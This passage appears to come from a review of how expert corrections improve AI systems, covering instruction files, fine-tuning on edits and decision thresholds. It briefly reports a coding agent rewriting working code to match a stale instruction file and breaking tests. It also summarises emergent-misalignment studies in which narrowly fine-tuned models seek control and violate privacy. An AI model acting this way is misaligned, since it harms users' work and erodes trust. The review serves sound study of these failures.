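Sometimes an expert can see what a model's mistakes have in common but can't say what the model should do instead. *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) uses descriptions of these shared features to correct image classifiers. Its tool shows a person images of one class, such as sliding doors, with those the model classified correctly on one side and those it missed on the other. The person then completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ____ in it."

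Another model, which scores how well an image matches a text, finds the images that fit the description. The tool reports how cleanly the description separates the errors from the successes, so the person can reword it. It then divides the training images of that class into those that match, $D_>$, and those that don't, $D_<$, and retrains the classifier's last layer to minimise

$$\max\left(\mathcal{L}(D_>), \mathcal{L}(D_<)\right)$$

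where $\mathcal{L}$ is the average loss over a group. This changes weights, but the person contributes only a few words and no new images.

The maximum matters because small groups barely affect an average. Suppose that 95 training images show sliding doors in buildings, with a loss of 0.1 each, and 5 show them on cars, with a loss of 2.0 each. The average over all 100 is 0.195, which seems fine, but the maximum is 2.0, so training has to reduce the loss on the car images.

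Twenty-six people without special training tried the tool on two sets of images, spending an average of 2.7 minutes on each. On photos of faces sorted by hair colour, accuracy for the worst-performing group rose from 31.1% to 83.7%, while overall accuracy fell from 95.4% to 93.2%. The gain was smaller and the loss larger on birds, where accuracy for the worst group rose from 63.4% to 69.8% and overall accuracy fell from 96.0% to 84.1%. These averages overstate the typical result because they include only each person's most successful description. Lee and colleagues themselves found 31 groups of images in ImageNet, a large public collection, that a standard model often got wrong. Retraining raised average accuracy on these groups from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2 points.

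### When a rule is worth more than examples

*Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances* (Karamanolakis, Hsu and Gravano, 2024) compares two ways an expert could spend an hour, correcting single cases or approving rules, on six text-sorting tasks such as detecting spam. In its method, INTERVAL, the expert labels one text, and a program proposes rules that would give the same label. The expert then accepts or rejects each rule. For a news story about India's prime minister, the expert might accept the rule "articles containing 'prime minister' are world news" but reject the same rule for "international", which is also common in business news. An accepted rule labels every text it matches, and a classifier is trained on the labeled texts.

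INTERVAL's classifier reached an average F1 of 82.8% after 100 questions to the expert, half about texts and half about rules. The best rival method asked all 100 questions about texts and reached 76.1%. INTERVAL matched that score after 10 questions.

Rules take longer to judge than examples, so the researchers also calculated how long judging a rule could take before it stopped being worthwhile. The limit averaged 5.2 times the time needed for an example, ranging from 2 times for sorting questions by type to 9 times for restaurant and shop reviews. If a doctor needs two minutes to check a letter, it would be worth spending up to about ten minutes judging a proposed rule at the average ratio, but only four at the lowest. Writing a rule from scratch probably takes longer than judging one.

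In all six tasks, the rules' precision predicted the classifier's performance better than the share of texts they covered did. One or two rules per example were enough, because additional rules tended to be redundant or less accurate.

The expert in these experiments was a program with access to the answer key. It accepted any rule that was right often enough across thousands of texts. A real doctor has to guess how often a rule holds in letters she has never read. The hospital can help by showing her a sample of the letters that the rule would change.

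### Analysts who edit the instructions themselves

Experts can also write a system's instructions themselves, without going through a developer. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI companion for a university's security operations centre, where analysts review alerts about possible intrusions. The companion gathers evidence on an alert and drafts the report that closes it. Its system prompt (the standing instructions the model reads first) specifies the order of the checks, when to abandon a line of inquiry and how to lay out the report. Analysts could edit this prompt, save several named versions and switch between them.

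The researchers compared drafts with final reports for 108 alerts handled by six analysts. The median similarity was 98.2% with prompts the analysts had written and 69.8% with the original prompt. Even a report that an analyst wrote from scratch scored about 50%, because it named the same computers and addresses as the draft.

Analysts chose both the alerts and the prompts, so this wasn't a controlled comparison, and those who liked the companion may have been more willing to write their own prompts. Similarity also doesn't measure accuracy. A revised standard prompt that changed only the layout reached 94.2%, so much of the gain may come from reports that look the way analysts want.

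The analysts seldom corrected the companion in conversation, sending a further message on only 17 of the 108 alerts, so most of the evidence about its faults comes from what they changed afterwards. One fault was a missing rule. The companion labelled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of these as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 were the same alert, triggered by a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that makes a computer reachable from the internet. University students often set up such tunnels, but none of the companion's tools provided that information.

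The wording of that rule would matter. A rule to close tunnel alerts as harmless would also cover an intruder who used the same service. "Students often run such tunnels, so check whose device it is" would supply the missing fact while still allowing a different conclusion.

### How rules conflict, age and crowd each other out

As rules accumulate, some will contradict each other. One of the Microsoft team's rules required its coding agents to close every connection after use, while another prohibited them from closing connections from a shared factory. The team resolved the conflict by narrowing the first rule, which was easy because the correct behaviour could be looked up. The eye doctors who disagreed about when patients could wash their hair had no established answer to consult.

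If nobody resolves a conflict between rules, the outcome may be arbitrary. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), a study of common faults in coding agents' instruction files, cites Anthropic's warning that its model Claude may pick either of two contradictory rules. The way people maintain these files makes conflicts likely. In *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 99 developers, and 78% said they changed rules to correct the AI's errors. They typically added a new prohibition and left the existing rules as they were. In a sample of 160 rule changes, the share of code and other files that complied with the rule rose from 49% before the change to 72% after it.

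Rules also become outdated. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, cite a survey of company projects in which 73.8% of instruction files had never been changed. To see what agents do with an outdated file, they built 40 small programming projects in which the file prescribed one convention and the existing code consistently used another. Two coding agents then added a feature to each project, and 90.1% of their choices followed the file.

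One agent, Claude Code, pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. The other, Codex CLI, rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those. Xu and Wu attribute this to training models to rank instructions above anything they read while working, a ranking that protects them against commands hidden in documents.

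In the study, adding one sentence that told the agent to follow the existing code when it conflicted with the file, and to report the conflict, raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. But the file was the outdated source in every project. A rule made from corrections is usually meant to contradict existing work. The hospital's old letters, for example, omit stopped medicines, so a sentence that favoured them over the new rules would undo the correction. The hospital could safely give precedence to the patient's chart on matters of fact, such as a dose, and still follow the rules on how to write the letter.

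Someone also has to delete rules, and people rarely do. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) traced 247,694 instructions through the history of 1,867 software projects and found that the average file more than tripled in length. The longer an instruction had been in a file, the less likely anyone was to delete it individually. Two thirds of the instructions that disappeared were removed when somebody replaced most of a file at once.

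The proposed explanation is that people forget why a rule exists, and removing it then feels risky. Testing doesn't easily show whether a rule is still needed. If two rules do the same job, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both brings the fault back. To be certain, one would have to test every combination of rules, and a typical file's 39 rules have 2³⁹, or about 550 billion. If the reason for a rule is recorded, a single check is enough, but only 0.9% of the instructions had a recorded reason.

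Chakrabarti then had AI models maintain sets of instructions for 51 rounds. When the models noted the reason beside each rule, they ended with 1.4% more rules than necessary, compared with 211.3% more when they kept no notes. The notes didn't make the instructions more effective, since both versions satisfied the same 44% of the requirements.

Models follow a smaller share of the instructions in a long list than in a short one. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) gave three models between one and twenty simple instructions at a time, such as a word limit. All three models followed a single instruction about 96% of the time. With twenty, the share they followed fell to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini. The instructions were combined at random, so some sets were impossible to satisfy, and more recent models may cope better.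 Having a model merge overlapping instructions and state which one takes priority in a conflict raised the weakest model's share by 11 percentage points but did not reliably help the strongest.

In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), none of five models produced an answer that satisfied every rule once there were 80. This is a strict standard, since a model that followed each rule 97% of the time, independently of the others, would satisfy all 80 in only 9% of its answers (0.97⁸⁰). The order of the rules also matters, but its effect depends on the model. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports that Llama and Qwen models follow rules better at the start of a list, and Claude and Gemini models at the end.

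Some rules never reach the model. Claude Code keeps an index of notes it writes for itself, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the program drops everything beyond a size limit when it next loads the index.

Most of the hospital's rules concern only a few letters, so the model doesn't need all of them every time. A program can check each rule's condition against the patient's record and pass on only the rules that apply. If the patient takes no half-tablets, for example, the program leaves out the rules about them. The conditions have to be right, however, because if one wrongly fails to match, the model won't receive that rule.

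## Retraining the model on corrections

Some corrections are easier to show than to state. A doctor may adjust how certain a diagnosis sounds in letter after letter without being able to write down the rule she follows. Fine-tuning the model on her edits may teach it to do the same, with no extra text in the prompt. But people can't read the new weights as they would a written rule, and training may also change behaviour that nobody complained about.

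### Three ways to train on an edit pair

Let $x$ be a patient's record, $y$ the model's draft and $y'$ the doctor's final version. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* compares three ways of learning from many such cases.

The simplest is to imitate the edited version. Training looks for the model $\pi$ that makes the edited letters as probable as possible. Over all the letters, it maximises the average of

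$$\log \pi(y' \mid x)$$

This ignores the draft and assumes that the edited letter is a good one. If the doctor fixed only the worst fault, it is merely better than the draft. Preference training relies on that comparison alone. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), first measures how many times as probable a text $z$ has become since training began:

$$r(z) = \frac{\pi(z \mid x)}{\pi_0(z \mid x)}$$

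Here $\pi_0$ is the model before training. DPO then maximises the average of

$$\log \sigma\big( \beta \, [\log r(y') - \log r(y)] \big)$$

where $\beta$ is a setting and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start $r$ is 1 for both texts, and $\sigma$ gives 0.5. If training doubles the probability of the edited letter and halves that of the draft, then $\sigma$ gives 0.8 (with $\beta = 1$).

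The third way treats the size of the edit as a cost. A program counts the words the doctor inserted, deleted or replaced and divides by the length of the draft. A second model $f$ learns to predict this cost, and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts, then looks for drafts with a low predicted cost:

$$\min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ f(x, y) + \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} \right]$$

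The second term penalises the model for straying from its old behaviour.

When the doctor leaves a letter unedited ($y' = y$), the two halves of the preference formula cancel, so the model learns nothing from that letter. The imitation and cost formulas both treat it as a perfect draft, even if the doctor only skimmed it. The cost formula also weights edits by the share of words changed, regardless of their importance. Correcting one dose in a 200-word letter scores 0.005, while cutting a 40-word paragraph as a matter of taste scores 0.2, forty times as much.

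### Why none of the three always wins

The theory behind these methods assumes that experts' edits lean towards better letters in a regular way. If $q(y' \mid x, y)$ is the probability that an expert turns draft $y$ into $y'$, and $\pi^*$ is the ideal model, then

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

For example, if experts change letter A into letter B 60% of the time and B into A 20% of the time, the ideal model writes B three times as often as A. "Ideal" means that the model's drafts need little editing and the model doesn't differ too much from the old one, so the theory can't distinguish a correct edit from a mistaken one. The theory also assumes that experts turn any draft into the best possible letter with at least some small probability $\gamma$.

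Under these assumptions, imitation can close only part of the gap between the model and the ideal. It is guaranteed to leave at most a share $1 - \gamma$ of the gap. If $\gamma$ is 0.3, up to 70% may remain, however many edits the hospital collects. Preference training doesn't have this limit, but the edit pairs have to cover the kinds of letters the new model might write. Learning from cost doesn't need the rule about how experts edit. It works best when the old model already writes some good drafts and the cost is easy to predict.

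The researchers tested imitation and preference training, but not the cost method, which they found hard to implement. A language model played a user with hidden wishes, such as "bullet points" for one type of article and a question-and-answer style for another. A thorough user edited drafts to meet every wish, while a partial user met only a random few each time. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails, then had it write 200 new drafts for the thorough user. The table gives the average edit cost, so lower is better.

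| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both in one formula | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, models learned almost nothing from imitating partially edited summaries. When the edits were thorough, preference training produced worse summaries than no training. Some preference-trained models repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers cut off these repetitions before scoring.

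Adding the imitation and preference objectives together gave by far the best summaries but barely helped with emails after partial edits. The last row is an ensemble that keeps all the trained models and picks one for each new draft. It picks the model with the lowest value of

$$\frac{C}{N} - \alpha \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}}$$

where $C$ is the total cost of editing that model's drafts so far, $N$ is the number of drafts it has written, and $t$ counts the drafts from all models. The second term gives rarely used models another chance. This ensemble was never the best in any column, but it was never far behind either. On the researchers' own measure of the worst shortfall, it was practically level with the combined formula (0.159 against 0.161).

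A hospital might hesitate to test several models at once on patients. It could first compare the models on saved letters, but it would then have to estimate how much doctors would edit drafts they have never seen.

### Separating requirements from refinements

All three objectives treat an edit as a single lesson. Li and colleagues designed SLIFT, their method for learning from chat feedback, to separate changes that belong in every answer from changes that suit only some. It has five steps:

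1. The original model splits a user's message into single points.
2. It labels each point by comparing it with the original request. A Fix is something every valid answer must satisfy, such as a factual correction. A Spec is a compatible refinement that a valid answer could omit, such as an analogy from the kitchen. A Null gives the model nothing to learn, for example because the user has moved on to an unrelated request.
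3. The Fix points train a component called the Generalist, which writes the default answer.
4. The Spec points train another component, the Specialist. It reads the request and the Generalist's answer, then outputs either KEEP or APPLY with a short instruction.
5. In use, the Generalist answers first. If the Specialist outputs APPLY, the Generalist revises its answer once.

Both components are adapters, small sets of added weights that leave the original ones fixed. The Generalist learns by self-distillation, like the model in Kara and Ersoy's experiment. At each position $t$ in a saved answer, its loss is

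$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t^G \,\|\, p_t^H) + \lambda_B \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t^G \,\|\, p_t^B)$$

and training minimises the average over positions. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of predictions are and is 0 when they match. The Generalist's predictions are $p^G$, the original model's predictions after reading the Fix are $p^H$, and its predictions without the Fix are $p^B$. The first term pulls the Generalist towards the corrected behaviour. The second is an anchor that pulls it back towards the old behaviour, with a weight $\lambda_B$ of 0.5.

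At that weight, the loss is lowest when $p^G$ is proportional to $(p^H)^{2/3}(p^B)^{1/3}$. Suppose the original model begins a diagnosis with "probable" 20% of the time and with "definite" otherwise, and that a Fix about matching the certainty of the notes raises the rate of "probable" to 90%. The Generalist would then begin with "probable" about 73% of the time.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 15,000 pieces of feedback from real users:

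| Training method | Following instructions | Open-ended answers | Knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 | 44.5 | 62.3 |
| Imitation | 81.8 | 43.4 | 61.7 |
| Preference | 82.0 | 43.8 | 61.9 |
| Self-distillation from the whole message | 79.8 | 41.8 | 60.5 |
| SLIFT, Generalist only | 84.4 | 47.0 | 62.2 |
| SLIFT | 86.4 | 47.7 | 62.2 |

All three simpler methods made the model worse. This conflicts with the experiment by Kleine Buening and colleagues, in which self-distillation from unfiltered messages improved the same model on all five tests. The two teams used different conversations and training settings. For the imitation and preference methods, Li and colleagues also adjusted the weights in steps 25 times as large as SLIFT's and made four times as many passes through the data, which may account for some of the decline.

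Their ablations, which removed one part of the method at a time, support keeping the two kinds of change separate. When the Generalist also learned from Spec points, the score for following instructions fell from 86.4 to 82.9, almost to its starting value. The score fell to 72.2 when the Specialist was trained only on examples of APPLY, presumably because the Specialist then changed answers that were already right. None of the ablations removed the anchor, so its contribution is unknown.

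Real feedback was also harder to use than simulated feedback. An AI judge rated 50% of real users' first follow-up messages as relevant, specific and usable, compared with 97% of simulated ones. Only about a fifth of the points from real users were Fixes.

In the hospital, SLIFT would first need a filter for ungrounded edits, like the one Jeong and colleagues built. Without it, a doctor's edit that adds the morning's blood results would count as a Fix, because a valid discharge letter must include them.

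### Turning a reason into a constraint

An expert may also object to the reason behind a prediction. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a model meant to set priorities for patients with pneumonia. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the model learned that it lowers the risk of returning to hospital, because patients with asthma in its data had received better care.

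Their method lets an expert mark inputs that a prediction shouldn't depend on. For case $n$ and input $d$, the mark $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the input is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

$$-\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk} \log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d} \left( A_{nd} \, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_{k} \log \hat{y}_{nk} \right)^{2} \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

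The first term is small when the model gives a high probability $\hat{y}_{nk}$ to the right class. The derivative in the second term measures how much the predictions shift when an input changes slightly, so this term penalizes the model whenever its predictions depend on a marked input. The third term keeps the weights $\theta$ small.

Ross and colleagues trained models on images of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in training but was random in the test. An ordinary model reached 55% accuracy, compared with 96% on images without squares. Marking the squares as irrelevant brought accuracy back to about 96%.

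The expert doesn't have to mark every case. In an experiment with small coloured images, about 1,000 marked examples (5% of the data) switched the model from one rule to another. Fifty were enough when every batch of training data included some of them.

Choosing $\lambda_1$ is hard because a model that uses a misleading clue will score better on test cases that contain the same clue. Ross and colleagues suggest raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equal. If nobody can say which inputs are irrelevant, they train a series of models, penalise each for relying on the inputs that the earlier ones used, and let an expert choose the model with the best reasons.

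The penalty would not fully repair the pneumonia model. It would teach the model to ignore asthma, but a doctor wants asthma to raise the predicted risk. This requires a constraint on the direction of the effect, like the one on population in the funding example, and Ross and colleagues leave such constraints to future work. Their method also suits inputs that mean something on their own, such as a diagnosis, because it is harder to say which individual pixels, or which numbers inside a language model, should be irrelevant.

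### Keeping a remark from spreading

*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) found that models tend to apply feedback too widely. For example, a model given the feedback "don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" may also stop using them in emails to friends. The paper introduces C3PO, a method designed to prevent this.

C3PO turns one sentence of feedback into three sets of training examples. If the feedback is to answer Python coding questions with code alone, GPT-4 writes requests to which it applies, such as one for a basic queue in Python. It also writes near misses, such as whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing. Unrelated requests, such as a question about the Haitian revolution, come from an existing collection. The model being trained answers all of them, then revises only the answers to which the feedback applies. The loss is

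$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\text{applies}) + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\text{unrelated}) + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\text{near miss})$$

The first term trains the model to prefer its revised answers to its original ones. The other two train it to imitate its original answers wherever the feedback doesn't apply.

Stephan and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B, a small model, using 100 pieces of feedback. A perfect method would score 1 in the first column and 0 in the second.

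| Method | Follows the feedback where it applies | Changes behaviour elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Same, reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Imitation of the revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Preference training without the last two terms | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The model followed the feedback most closely with the prompt, but many of its other answers also changed, even though the prompt included an instruction to apply the feedback only where relevant. Newer models probably judge relevance better, so this disadvantage may have shrunk since 2024. GPT-4 wrote much of the training data and also judged most of the results.

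The hospital already has some near misses for its rule about stopped medicines: the antibiotic drip that ended in hospital and the metformin that the ward paused and restarted. In both cases, the letter should stay as it was. These examples would be more useful in training than random letters because they show where the rule stops applying.

### How Airbnb filtered its staff's edits

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback*, describe a system that Airbnb uses in customer support. A language model writes short notes during a conversation, and staff can correct them. Each correction goes into the prompt at once, so later notes build on the corrected text. The company also saves the pairs for training, after three checks:

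1. A language model checks whether each edited note is correct and complete, and people review a sample.
2. A stronger model rewrites the edited notes that fail.
3. A language model and human reviewers compare the versions before and after the edit, and the company keeps only pairs with a clear improvement.

This removes many edits that reflect one person's taste or an unusual case. But in the second step, an AI's wording replaces the employee's, so the model learns partly from another model.

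The company had already fine-tuned its model on 30,000 examples, which raised an overall quality score from 0.787 to 0.879. Training on about 8,000 more examples, taken from the edits, raised it to 0.885. Completeness improved most, from 0.824 to 0.842, while truthfulness was already at 0.995 and had little room to rise. The overall gain was small, though too consistent across 1,200 conversations to be chance. Wu and colleagues did not train a model on unfiltered edits, so their results don't show how much filtering helped.

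Staff also reportedly spent 3% less time on each case. That figure compares notes written during conversations with a single summary written at the end, so it doesn't measure the value of learning from edits.

### What a model loses when it learns

Fine-tuning on letters can weaken a model at other tasks. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, measured this catastrophic forgetting by training models on one task and testing them on others. They compared imitating a larger model's correct answers with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and earns a reward for correct ones. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points:

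| Trained task | Imitation: gain | Imitation: loss on other tasks | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) confirms that imitation forgets more, though it found that imitation also learned the new task faster.

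A hospital can't simply switch to reinforcement learning, because no program can mark a discharge letter right or wrong the way it can mark an arithmetic puzzle. But Chen, Razin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting mainly because the model learns from its own recent answers. Imitation also caused little or no forgetting when the model wrote new answers before each pass through the data and learned from the correct ones. Answers written only before training began didn't give the same protection.

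Edited drafts consist largely of the model's own words, so they may do less harm than letters that doctors wrote from scratch, although this experiment didn't test edited drafts. The result also suggests collecting new edits after each release instead of reusing old ones indefinitely. However, errors that doctors overlook can grow from one round of retraining to the next.

Adapters don't prevent forgetting either. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained adapters less than 0.5% the size of the model, and its general abilities still declined badly, even with small datasets. Two additions almost eliminated the problem. One is a penalty on moving away from the original model's predictions, much like SLIFT's anchor:

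$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} + \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{new}} \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The other approach is replay, which mixes older material into the training data. Companies rarely publish the data they trained a model on, so Riemer and colleagues used ordinary web text instead. Replaying one example for every new one doubles the computation required. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes another form of replay, in which the original model answers ordinary chat requests and its answers are added to the training data.

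*RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the further retraining moves a model's predictions from the original ones, the more the model forgets. Chen, Razin and colleagues found that this doesn't always hold, so a small distance is some evidence that the old abilities remain, but they still need to be tested. Abilities that seem lost may also still be there. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites work in which fine-tuning distorted a model's inference about which task it was given without erasing its ability to do the task.

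### Broad changes after narrow training

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior far outside the subject of the training data. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on bad examples of one narrow kind, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that most of the effect disappears if the training data presents the same code as material for a security course. The model therefore seems to learn something about the intention behind the examples.

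Training on wrong advice has the same effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes training GPT-4o on incorrect answers to 6,000 generated questions in each of several subjects. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, such as telling people never to see a doctor. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) notes that harmless versions of such datasets don't cause comparable misalignment, so the misalignment comes from the content rather than from fine-tuning itself.

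The cause of this broad misalignment is still in dispute. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* attributes it to a pattern of activity already present in the model. Blocking this pattern during training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), published a few months later, still describes the cause as an open question. It adds that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice give harmful recommendations.

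The danger is probably much smaller for a hospital, because its edits are mostly right, whereas these experiments used datasets of deliberately bad answers. But subtle medical errors are the kind of mistake a tired expert might leave in a letter. Spreading the errors across more subjects doesn't help either, since broad misalignment increased when researchers divided a fixed amount of bad data this way.

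### When retraining is worth its cost

The running cost of a written rule is rarely a reason to retrain. Sending a 60-token rule with each of 50,000 letters a year adds 3 million tokens, which cost $7.50 at an assumed price of $2.50 per million. Forty such rules cost $300 a year. Checking a retrained model costs more than that, because a doctor who spends two minutes on each of 300 letters needs ten hours.

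The calculation changes at the volume Wu and colleagues use for their cost estimates, which is one request per second, or about 31.5 million a year. Adding forty rules (2,400 tokens) to each request would then cost about $190,000 a year at the same price per token. Wu and colleagues also estimate that serving their own fine-tuned model costs $100,000 a year, compared with $475,000 for GPT-4o, which scored slightly lower overall. Most of that benefit came from the first round of fine-tuning, not from the edits.

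Retraining makes more sense when experts agree on a change but can't put it into words, thousands of examples are available, and the desired behaviour is unlikely to change soon. It may also help when a model has so many rules that it starts to miss some. A rule is better when a guideline may change next month, because someone can withdraw the rule in a minute. If the answer can be calculated, a program is better still, such as those FD-SCoPE learns from corrections, because it applies the same calculation every time.

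The hospital can also use both approaches in sequence. It can put a rule in the prompt, refine the wording as exceptions turn up, and train the rule into the model with a method like C3PO once the wording has settled. The exceptions then serve as the near misses in training.

The hospital's recurring errors with half-tablet doses need a program, and those with stopped medicines need a written rule. The best candidate for retraining is how certain the letters make diagnoses sound, which requires judgement in each letter. But the hospital found only 15 edits to certainty in 60 edited letters. At that rate, it would need about 32,000 edited letters to collect as many examples as Airbnb used. In the meantime, it can tell the model to match the certainty of the notes and count how many of these edits doctors still make.

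## When the goal, the inputs or the area of use is wrong

Retraining moves a model closer to the target its developers chose, so it can't fix a badly chosen target. In the invented hospital, every round of training on complete summaries makes the letters more complete, but the family doctors want a short list of actions and remain as dissatisfied as before. Correcting single letters doesn't help either while the system keeps the same goal, inputs and area of use.

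### Signs of a strategic fault

One sign of a missing input is that experts correct similar cases in opposite directions. Suppose half of the letters go to family doctors, and the ward doctors cut these to one page. The other half go to nursing homes, which need details of daily care, so the ward doctors extend them to three pages. If the model's inputs don't include the recipient and the loss is squared error, the best single length for similar records is two pages, which is wrong by a page every time. More examples won't reduce this error, but adding the recipient to the inputs could remove it.

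Contradictory corrections can also come from doctors with different preferences. To check for this, the hospital can sort the corrections by recipient, ward and doctor. If the direction of the edits depends on which doctor made them, the cause is probably preference, but if it depends on who receives the letter, the model probably lacks an input.

A fault may also return after each retraining if the team uses the wrong measure to choose which version to release. Suppose the hospital adds 500 shortened letters to its training data but still compares versions of the model by counting how many facts from the record their letters include. Shorter letters score badly on this measure, so the team keeps releasing the version that writes long ones, even though the doctors' corrections were right and are in the training data.

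When experts call an output correct but useless, it can be a sign that the system has the wrong goal. The family doctors would find no errors in the four-page letters, so if the hospital asked them only whether each letter was accurate, their answers would look like approval. Edits that rely on information the model never received, such as the morning's blood results, suggest that the inputs are incomplete.

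People who review one case at a time may be unable to see a strategic fault. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it before anyone had evaluated it independently. An evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Dismissing one false alert reveals little about the overall rate, and missed patients produce no alert for a doctor to correct.

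### One threshold behind many misses

Many systems estimate a probability and act when it reaches a threshold. Suppose the hospital has a second model, which estimates the chance that a patient's kidneys will get worse within two weeks of discharge. If the chance reaches the threshold, the system books an early blood test. The doctors consider a missed case as bad as nine unnecessary tests.

If the probability is $p$, booking a test has an expected cost of $1 \times (1-p)$, because the test is unnecessary with probability $1-p$. Not booking one has an expected cost of $9p$. Booking is therefore better when $9p > 1-p$, which means when $p > 0.1$. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, give the general formula for the threshold:

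$$c = \frac{C_{10} - C_{00}}{C_{10} + C_{01} - C_{00} - C_{11}}$$

The first index is the decision (1 for acting) and the second is the truth (1 for a real case). Here a false alarm has a loss of $C_{10} = 1$, a miss has a loss of $C_{01} = 9$ and correct decisions have no loss, so the threshold is $c = 1/10$. A threshold of 0.5 would be right only if both mistakes were equally bad.

Suppose the model's estimates for 1,000 patients are accurate:

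| Estimated chance | Patients | Patients whose kidneys get worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20 | 12 |
| 0.4 | 60 | 24 |
| 0.2 | 120 | 24 |
| 0.02 | 800 | 16 |

The threshold then determines which mistakes the system makes:

| Threshold | Tests booked | Cases caught | Unnecessary tests | Missed cases | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 64 | 584 |
| 0.3 | 80 | 36 | 44 | 40 | 404 |
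| 0.1 | 200 | 60 | 140 | 16 | 284 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 76 | 924 | 0 | 924 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the doctors see 64 misses that look unrelated. One patient had started a new heart medicine, another was dehydrated and a third had been given contrast dye for a scan. A search for a shared medical cause might well find nothing, because the link between 48 of these patients is their estimate, which was 0.2 or 0.4. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 catches all 48. The other 16 had an estimate of 0.02, and catching them would take 784 more unnecessary tests, or 49 for each case.

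Training the model on the missed cases wouldn't help in the same way, since its estimates were already right. The team could make each real case count nine times in training, which would raise an estimate of 0.2 to $1.8 / (1.8 + 0.8)$, or about 0.69. With the threshold still at 0.5, the system would book tests for the right patients. But a doctor who read "69%" on the screen would badly overestimate the patient's risk.

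A new threshold works only if the estimates are accurate. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a model whose estimates have been divided by ten. It still ranks patients in the right order, but a patient with a 40% risk of cancer appears to have a 4% risk and may decline a biopsy. The hospital should therefore check that about 20% of the patients with an estimated risk of 20% get worse.

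Changing the threshold also can't fix a model that barely distinguishes sick patients from healthy ones. The Epic Sepsis Model ranked a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it only 63% of the time; guessing would get 50%. A lower threshold would catch more cases but add many false alerts. Such a model needs better inputs or has to be replaced.

### Finding out how experts weigh mistakes

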